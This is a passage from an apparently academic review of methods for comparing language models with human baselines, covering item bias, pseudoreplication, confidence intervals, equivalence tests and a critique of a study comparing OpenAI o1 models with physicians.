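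A fairer task can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Researchers who blame a low score on the way a task was given can test that hypothesis by giving the task another way.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. Lin gives examples. One research team said models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, because of a basic limit to their reasoning. A critic replied that some of the solutions were too long for the permitted output, and that some of the team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In another study, GPT-4 did not give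 a definite answer when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know. The model's score of zero on Contract 5, where its reply was unreadable, is the same kind of failure.

A high score can mislead too, if the model reaches it by a route that the test was not meant to reward. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why short exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people fall into only a few of them. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" is a smallest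 set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

If every way that people misunderstand a concept leads to at least one wrong answer on a test, then a person who answers every question correctly must understand the concept. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, and it could then pass the test without understanding it.

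Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise, produce and edit examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong. They were wrong about 27% of the time on the recognition task, which corresponds to the reported failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing.

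The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More seriously, no human group did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but some of the material was hard to judge, such as psychological biases in Reddit posts. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy may also miss it in a long anecdote. The argument about exams still holds, but the size of the gap between models and people is unknown.

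*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results on each with those of the original human study. In the n-back task, the respondent must say whether an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Like people, the models were more likely to respond wrongly to lures, which resemble a match but aren't one, than to control items. But they also reported false matches on ordinary items far more often than people did. A study that measured only the effect of lures would have found the models humanlike.

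### Equal totals, different items

Researchers can look for such differences in an ordinary exam by analyzing differential item functioning (DIF), a practical check on measurement invariance. This method compares two groups on one item at a time, among respondents with equal scores on the rest of the test. Those scores serve as a proxy for ability. Test developers use DIF to find unfair items, such as a mathematics problem whose difficult wording disadvantages second-language speakers.

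Suppose we compare students and chatbot attempts on one chemistry test item, including only those with the same total on the other items. If 60% of these students get the item right, their odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 90% of the chatbot attempts are right, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9. The odds ratio is $9/1.5 = 6$, whereas it would be 1 without differential item functioning (DIF).

One way to combine all the score levels is logistic regression:

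$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R G$$

$P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $R$ is the score on the other items, and $G$ is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the odds ratio is $e^{\beta_2}$ at every score, so a ratio of 6 means that $\beta_2$ is about 1.79. If 80% of students among stronger respondents get the item right, the same ratio implies that 96% of chatbots do. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the chatbots' advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as scores rise.

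Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can miss an advantage that applies to every item. If something made every item easier for chatbots, such as having seen the whole test in training, their totals would rise and the analysis would match them with stronger students, so the items might show no DIF. When chatbots and students have equal totals, an advantage on some items must be offset by a disadvantage on others. DIF can therefore show that a test works differently for the two groups, but not that it favours one of them overall.

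### Six chatbots on two exams

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The study used an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, so the 120 attempts per test came from only six chatbots.

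Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items. Chatbots did better than matched humans on four of the flagged chemistry items and worse on six. They did better on six of the flagged entrance-exam items and worse on four.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human examinees and repeated the analysis 50 times. The entrance exam produced no false alarms. In chemistry, three items were flagged in more than 10% of the repeats, and all three had almost no correlation with students' scores on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out items for which this correlation is below 0.2, which removes one of the ten chemistry items flagged in the original analysis.

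Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried an older technique, the Mantel–Haenszel method, which flagged many more items. On all 20 items that both methods flagged, the two disagreed about which group had the advantage. They regard the older method as noisy, but noise would not reverse every item, so one method's signs are probably reversed. The raw scores support the logistic results. On chemistry item 16, for example, 91.7% of chatbot attempts and 42.9% of students were correct, although the overall averages were similar, at about 76% and 71%.

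Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry items. The table gives the raw scores for seven of them, with the experts' explanations.

| Item | Students | Chatbots | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots avoided the common mistake of thinking that table salt consists of atoms |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots kept track of amounts and concentrations through several steps |
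| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots applied conservation of mass to the whole system, not only the metal |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students were better at reading incomplete diagrams and matching labels to them |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | As for item 6 |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Chatbots had trouble with the wording and a calculation in several steps |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Chatbots missed what "the same conditions" implied about gas volumes |

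The explanation for the diagrams is plausible. Items 6 and 7 may measure students' knowledge of chemistry, since nearly all of the students could read the diagrams, but mostly measure chatbots' ability to read diagrams. Without these two items, the chatbots' average lead would grow from 5 points to 9. The choice of items can therefore change the result of a comparison even when every item is a reasonable chemistry question.

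Other explanations have weaker support. The experts attribute the chatbots' errors on item 14 to long calculations, yet say the chatbots handled several steps well on item 16. They knew which group had done better on each item before they explained why, and they did not examine unflagged items, some of which may also have diagrams or long calculations. Their explanations are best treated as hypotheses. Researchers could test whether diagrams matter by giving new chatbots and students the same question with and without one.

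Pooling old and new chatbots is also a problem because their scores formed two separate clusters. An item that was hard only for the older chatbots may provide little information about the newer ones.

### When the output only has to be good enough

Many researchers can reply that they make no claim about mental processes. Groen and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to sort app reviews, and a correct label is equally useful however ChatGPT arrived at it. Lin largely agrees, arguing that a model used as a tool does not need to think as people do. It does need to be accurate and robust to changes in the prompt, and any probabilities it gives should be well calibrated. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly separate "human-level" performance, which means being right as often as people, from "human-like" performance, which includes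 similar errors and doubts. They point out that imitating human errors may be counterproductive for tasks such as proving theorems.

This reply works if the test items are a fair sample of the work. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But few employers need exam questions answered. They care about a job applicant's exam score because it predicts how well the applicant will do other things, and that prediction is based on experience with people. A study that uses contracts from a housing office's own files only needs to report which clauses the model gets right. If it uses a law exam instead, it needs evidence that the model's exam score predicts how well it handles real contracts.

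A model that outperforms people on one task may not do so on another. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that the rankings often hold on related tests. They add that this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, which is never true of a model and a person.

The reply also fails when users depend on more than accuracy. If junior staff refer doubtful clauses to a lawyer, the office relies on them to know when they are unsure. Hou and colleagues found that most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. A model as accurate as the staff could then let more errors through by referring the wrong clauses. The study tested open-weight models on psychological tasks, so an office would have to check the model it planned to use.

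Some tasks have no standard of good performance apart from what people think. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks, most of them about subjective matters such as humour, irony and moral permissibility. Participants agreed with the published answer on 69.7% of trials overall, but on only 45% when judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. A model could score well on the supportiveness benchmark by disagreeing with most people. For such tasks, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the model with the full spread of human answers, which requires data on how people vary as well as an answer key.

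## Statistical analysis of model runs and human participants

When 100 lawyers mark the same rental contracts, their scores differ because the lawyers differ in training, experience and care, so the scores are evidence about lawyers in general. The scores from 100 runs of one model differ only because of nondeterminism and are evidence about that model alone. Analysing the runs as if they were 100 participants is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many.

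Lin accepts that fresh runs of the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible replies. But they all come from the same parameters and training, so they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

### What a claim generalises over

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation (a single reply) from the unit of analysis (the level at which researchers draw their conclusion). Researchers who average 20 runs into one score for a model have 20 observations but only one model. The right unit depends on which sources of variation the claim generalizes over and which it treats as fixed.

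| Source of variation | What the study needs | What the claim can then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Several runs of each prompt | The model's usual performance, rather than one lucky or unlucky reply |
| Items | A sample of the relevant kind of item | Other contracts, rather than only those tested |
| People | Several people from a stated group | Tenancy lawyers, rather than these particular lawyers |
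| Prompts | Several reasonable wordings | Other users' wordings |
| Models | A sample of many models | Language models in general |

A study that tests one model with one prompt can support a useful claim if it specifies that model and prompt, but a claim about "language models" in general needs a much broader sample. Lin suggests testing about 20 models to get a stable estimate of how much models vary, and advises researchers who have only a few to describe those models without generalising. Even 20 may be too few for ordinary significance tests. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

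### Forty items answered ten times

Suppose a model answers each of 40 items ten times and gets 280 of the 400 answers right, or 70%. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/400}$, or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4.5 points.

Answers to the same item tend to agree, however. The within-item correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. It is 0 if the model has the same 70% chance on every item, and 1 if it always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance. With $m$ runs per item and $n$ answers in total,

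$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$. The 400 answers then give about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±12.9 points.

| Treatment of the 400 answers | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 400 | 65.5% to 74.5% |
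| Clustered by item | 49 | 57.1% to 82.9% |

Suppose experts scored 78%, ignoring for now any uncertainty in that figure. The model appears to be worse than the experts if we use the first interval, which excludes 78%, but the second interval includes it, so there we can't tell whether the model is worse.

Extra runs per item would hardly narrow the interval. Each item counts for at most $1/\rho$ independent answers (1.25 here) however many times it is run, so the effective sample can't exceed 50. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval only to ±12.7 points, whereas 160 items with ten runs each would narrow it to ±6.4 points.

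A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference answer. On the balanced part of their test, the correlations between a model's repeated judgements of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In Zhou and Wen's programming experiment, the median correlation was 0.74. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Each experiment used a single temperature, and a higher one would probably lower the correlation.

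Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item and calculating the standard error from those averages. This gives the right interval without estimating the correlation, and in the example it is the same ±12.9 points.

That interval applies to claims about new items of the same kind. If the 40 items are the whole task, such as an agency's complete list of standard clauses, only the variation between runs matters. The interval is then about ±2.0 points, and the 78% again lies outside it. The naive ±4.5 is therefore too narrow for claims about new items and too wide for claims about these 40. Zhou and Wen found the same pattern in real data, where the naive interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

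Items can also form clusters. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong. Allowing for this clustering widened the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. In the hypothetical study of rental contracts, the 50 clauses come from five contracts, so they may provide much less information than 50 independent items.

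All these intervals rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, even with a correction for clusters. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of about 56% to 81% for the effective sample of 49, which still includes 78%.

### The experts' own sampling error

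The experts' 78% is also an estimate. Suppose it is the average of five experts who each answered all 40 items, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then $10/\sqrt{5}$, or 4.5 points. With so few people, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives ±12.4 points, or about 66% to 90%. The model's 70% falls inside this interval, so even on these 40 items, the study can't show that the model is worse than experts in general, although it scored lower than the average of these five.

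With 20 experts and the same standard deviation, the interval would be ±4.7 points and would exclude 70%. More model runs can't substitute for more experts, because a hundred runs per item would reduce the standard error of the model's score on these items to 0.3 points but leave the experts' standard error at 4.5 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for a measure of uncertainty on the human baseline.

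Pseudoreplication can happen on the human side as well, if researchers count five experts' answers to 40 items as 200 independent answers. A mixed-effects model, a type of regression, can allow for differences between items and between people at once:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_j + u_i + v_j$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that respondent $j$ gets item $i$ right, $G_j$ is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person, $u_i$ is how easy the item is, and $v_j$ is how far the respondent is above or below the group's average. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used this kind of analysis to compare people and models on a grammar test with invented words in four languages.

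The equation also shows that a study with one model can't separate $\beta_1$, the difference between models and people in general, from $v_j$, what is particular to that model. The researchers can still say how this model compares with the experts, for instance that it scored higher than one of the five.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

A large number of participants or runs can't make up for a narrow choice of items and wordings. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains this with a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some of each at random, and her nouns happen to be easier than her verbs. If she tests enough people, she will find that they spell nouns significantly better. A second experimenter with different words may find a significant difference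 in the opposite direction.

Two studies that use different words can each reach a correct result for the words they tested. The mistake, called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, is to assume that any other words would have the same effect, when the effect varies with the words chosen.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. They asked it to count words in a list, find the maximum or median of a list of numbers, sort numbers, and multiply. Each condition generally had 500 trials with freshly generated inputs, and the model gave about 37,000 replies in all. Each counting list repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", in random order, and GPT-4 had to count how often the first of the two appeared.

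| Words in the list | Original question | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | "Mango" 70% likely instead of 50% | List placed before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20 words, placing the list before the question raised the score by 28 points, well outside the usual margin of error of ±4.4 points on the original score. The direction of such effects was also hard to predict. Attaching a person's name to each of 15 numbers raised accuracy at finding the median from 53% to 90%, but lowered accuracy at sorting from 95% to 36%. When GPT-4 multiplied a two-digit number by a four-digit one, it was right 69% of the time with the factors in one order and 80% in the other.

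Not all of these changes are trivial. Making "mango" more common raises the correct count in a list of 20 from about 10 to about 14, and GPT-4 tended to count too low. Ball and colleagues assume that such changes would make no difference to people, but they didn't test any people. They also chose tasks that may be especially hard for this type of model, and asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

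The GPT-4 scores are now out of date. The small average losses in *Brittlebench* suggest that newer models are less sensitive to some changes, though those losses came from different tasks. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 newer models on cultural-values scenarios, which have no right answers. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

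A stable ranking among models gives little assurance that a comparison with people is also stable. If a new framing lowers every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but some models may fall below the human baseline. The human score would have to fall by the same amount for the comparison to stay the same.

### Paired comparison on the same items

When people and a model answer the same items, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and part of that luck cancels out in the difference. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

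$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of item scores. In the worked example, the model's standard error from the choice of items is 6.6 points. Suppose the experts' is 4.7 and the correlation is 0.5. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a difference of −8 ± 15.9 points, and a paired analysis gives −8 ± 11.5. This gain in precision costs nothing, though the result is still inconclusive, and variation among experts would widen the interval again. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models.

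Researchers often use McNemar's test for answers scored as right or wrong. It counts only the items that one side got right and the other got wrong. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare five physicians with six models on 90 exam questions. The physicians scored 85.6% and the models 94.4%, a difference of eight questions, with a p-value of 0.08. These figures are consistent with 12 questions that only the models got right and four that only the physicians got right, in which case the test used only 16 of the 90 questions.

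The 94.4% is a group score that counts a question as correct if at least three of the six models got it right. This rule is generous because it counts a three–three tie as correct. The physicians' score used one person's answer on some questions and an agreed or majority result on the rest.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Prem and colleagues found no significant difference, but they state that their study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 14 to 15 points and was not designed to show equality. With the split of 12 and four, the data are compatible with anything from almost no gap to a lead of about 17 points for the models.

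A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A small or noisy study will rarely find a significant difference, even when one exists. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* compared nine models with three groups of physicians on clinical questions and found no significant difference between any model and any group. Attending physicians averaged 2.81 points, while ChatGPT-4o mini scored a perfect 3 and ChatGLM scored 2.35. The lack of a significant difference does not show that either model and the physicians are equally good at answering these questions.

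An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis to reject is then that the difference is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\mu_1 - \mu_2| \ge \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: |\mu_1 - \mu_2| < \varepsilon$$

The usual test for equivalence is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the data rule out the model being worse by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the other whether they rule out it being better by $\varepsilon$ or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the scores are equivalent within the margin $\varepsilon$. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

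If the experts' 78% is again taken as exact, the 90% interval for the difference in the worked example runs from −18.8 to +2.8 points. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if the model had scored exactly 78% with the same variance, the researchers would have needed nearly 190 items to show equivalence.

A large study can find differences that are statistically significant but small. *NOLLI* (2026) compared scores on English and Korean versions of puzzles. The difference was statistically significant for four of 12 models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

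Whether a finding of equivalence is sound depends on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between raters. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, sets the margin as a fraction of the variation among the human annotators. This bases the margin on differences people already tolerate, but it also makes equivalence easier to show when annotators are inconsistent.

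If researchers only need to show that a model is not much worse than people, they can test non-inferiority, which uses only the lower margin. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage in 201 patients. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed the complication had a higher predicted risk than one who did not (0.5 for guessing). They set a margin of 0.10 in advance, and the model met it against both specialists with data from day 1, from days 1 and 3, and from days 1, 3 and 5.

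The researchers set the non-inferiority margin in advance, so they could not fit it to the result, but 0.10 is generous. The lowest specialist AUC was 0.712, so a model with only slightly more than half that specialist's advantage over guessing could still have passed. The result also depended on the response format. The specialists chose one of four risk bands, while the model gave a percentage. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the same four bands, they could no longer show non-inferiority with the day 1 data.

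### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

In most studies, researchers can make many comparisons by varying the model, prompt, metric and human group, and extra model runs cost little. If there are no real differences and they make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result.

Corrections for multiple comparisons deal with part of this problem. Suppose a study compares five models with experts and gets p-values of 0.008, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure, so only the first model differs significantly from the experts. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the same p-values, in order,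 with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three models differ significantly.

Lin recommends Holm's method for a few preregistered main comparisons and the Benjamini–Hochberg method for a limited set of exploratory ones. For open-ended exploration, he recommends reporting intervals without claiming significance.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison the researchers made, including those with prompts they later abandoned. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, therefore runs and corrects all pairwise comparisons between the models it is given, not only those the user wants to report. It can't count models or prompts that the user leaves out.

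Picking the best model after seeing the scores tends to inflate its score through luck, just as picking the best prompt does. In Zhou and Wen's ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours were statistically indistinguishable, including those within the top three, so the top model may rank first partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the model in advance or, as with a prompt, by choosing it on separate items.

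## Comparisons with physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) tested two reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 series on medical reasoning tasks. It led to headlines about AI outperforming emergency doctors. The abstract reports that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. The six experiments differed in their physicians and scoring methods, and the evidence is much stronger in some than in others.

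### Six experiments

Five of the experiments used o1-preview, released in September 2024, and the last used the full o1, released three months later. Both are long out of date, and newer models would probably score higher. In the table, ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. Attending physicians are fully qualified, and residents are still training in a specialty.

| Task | Physicians | Model's result | Physicians' result |
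|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for 143 published hard cases | Clinicians in an earlier study, for 101 of the cases | Correct diagnosis listed in 78.3% (70.7% to 84.8%) | Lower than the model's on the shared cases |
| Write up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases, at four stages each | Attending physicians and residents in an earlier study | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Perfect score on 28 of 80 (attending) and 16 of 72 (residents) |
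| Plan the care of five patients | 46 physicians in an earlier trial, with reference works and web search | Median 89% | Median 34%; model ahead by 48.4 points (38.3 to 58.5) |
| Diagnose six unpublished cases | 25 physicians in an earlier trial, with conventional resources | Median 97% | Median 74%; model ahead by 20.2 points (−0.4 to 40.9) |
| Estimate the probability of disease in five cases | 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in an earlier study | Similar to GPT-4; much closer to the reference than clinicians on one heart case | Much more varied estimates |
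| List possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients | Two attending physicians, tested alongside the model | 67.1% at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% at triage |

### Physicians from earlier studies

Only the two physicians in the emergency experiment did their task for this study. The other human scores came from earlier studies that used the same cases. Researchers call such a comparison group a historical control.

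The scores for planning care come from a randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024. All 92 physicians had conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The scores for the six unpublished cases come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a similar trial with 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine.

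Random assignment made the two groups within each trial comparable with each other, but not with a model tested later. If the later graders were more lenient, their leniency inflated the model's lead. They also could not grade blind to authorship, because the model wrote all the new answers.

Leniency alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 48 points. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd puts more weight on the scoring rules. A question on unexplained weight loss was worth 19 points across 22 items, with no deduction for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient had enough to eat. If the hypothetical study of rental contracts similarly awarded a point for every unlawful clause found and deducted nothing for false alarms, a participant could get full marks by calling all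 50 clauses unlawful.

This is a sound objection to the size of o1-preview's lead, but list length probably doesn't explain all of it. GPT-4 can also write long lists, and it scored a median of only 42% under the same rules. However, o1-preview may have written much longer answers than GPT-4. Researchers could check this by limiting every participant to the same number of tests.

The confidence interval for the lead is also too narrow for a claim about new patients. In the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview answered each of the five cases once, and the interval ran from 31.7 to 66.3 points. For the published version, it answered each case three times, and the interval narrowed to 38.3 to 58.5 points. The ten extra answers probably account for most of this change, although they contain no information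 about new patients. The preprint's statistical model allowed some cases to be harder than others for everybody, but it did not allow o1-preview's lead to vary from case to case.

On the six unpublished cases, the model led physicians by 20 points. Brodeur and colleagues say it performed "comparably" because the lead was not statistically significant, but the data are about as compatible with a lead of 40 points as with none. The critic makes the same mistake in citing this result as a sign that the model has little or no advantage on tasks that need focused judgement.

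In the experiment on probabilities, Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models'. This is expected because the clinicians' estimates came from 553 people and o1-preview's came from 100 runs of one model.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Two of the researchers graded o1-preview's lists of diagnoses for the published cases using the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5 and gives full marks to a list that contains the exact diagnosis. They also graded the tests the model proposed to order next, giving 2 for a plan nearly identical to the real one, 1 for a helpful plan and 0 for an unhelpful one. No physicians wrote test plans for comparison, so this part has no human baseline and measures agreement with the plan in the published case.

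The graders gave the same score to 84% of the lists of diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.66. According to the preprint, they gave the same score to 113 of 132 test plans, or 86%, but kappa was only 0.28. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.856 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} = 0.80$$

Chance agreement was therefore about 80% for the test plans, compared with about 53% for the lists of diagnoses. The published version reports agreement on 113 of 130 test plans and a kappa of 0.26, which implies chance agreement of about 82%. Two graders would agree that often by chance if each gave the top mark to 90% of the plans and the middle mark to the rest, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. These figures are rough because the researchers' version of kappa gave partial credit for near misses.

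Brodeur and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappa to this imbalance. The low kappa leaves little evidence that the graders could reliably tell a correct plan from a merely helpful one, although it does not mean that they were careless. They initially disagreed on 17 plans, and after discussion gave 17 plans less than the top mark. The finding that o1-preview chose the right tests in 87.5% of cases would be more convincing if the graders had also received some deliberately mediocre plans and marked them down.

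### Cases the model may have seen in training

The 143 cases appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in a series that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. If a model's training text included a case, the model might reproduce the published diagnosis instead of inferring it from the case. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, inflates the score on those items without making the model better at diagnosing new patients.

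OpenAI's main training data for o1-preview ended in October 2023, so Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's performance on cases from before and after that date. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34). The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.59).

This check for contamination is weak because it includes only 34 later cases. The difference is 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +23 points. The data are therefore compatible with no contamination, but also with a gain of 20 points on cases the model had seen. If the model's true accuracy were 80% on the earlier cases and 70% on the later ones, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

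Even with a larger sample, the later cases could hide the effect of contamination if they happened to be easier, or produce a similar effect if they were harder. Developers also continue to train models after the main stage, and may use newer text. The effect on this result is probably limited, though. If 73.5% were the model's true accuracy on all the cases, the overall figure would fall by only five points.

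Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, considers contamination unlikely but impossible to exclude. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he recommends a prospective study, which would follow new patients as they arrive. Unpublished cases are the second-best option. The fourth experiment used six diagnostic cases that have never been made public, to prevent contamination, and the emergency experiment used private hospital records.

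### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected patients who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were admitted. They copied text from each patient's record at three stages: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Using only this text, the o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

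Two other attending physicians, both among the paper's authors, had read the complete records, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis for each patient. The same two then graded the lists. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close, with the number of patients in parentheses.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
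|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 67.1% of the 76 patients, which was nine more patients than Physician 1 and 13 more than Physician 2. Because there were so few patients, that percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

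The study included only two physicians, so it cannot show how o1 compares with internists in general. At admission, the two physicians' scores differed by nine points, while o1 scored less than three points above the better of them.

The critic's letter presents the shrinking gap as a sign that the model's advantage fades as information accumulates. The gap may also have shrunk because, by the time the patient was admitted, the record included the treating team's assessment, and anyone could score well by repeating it. Both explanations may be partly right, and researchers could separate them by removing the team's conclusions from the record.

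The graders gave exactly the same score to only 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51, and settled their differences by discussion. A disagreement could affect the result only if it crossed the line between 3 and 4, because scores of 4 and 5 both counted as a success.

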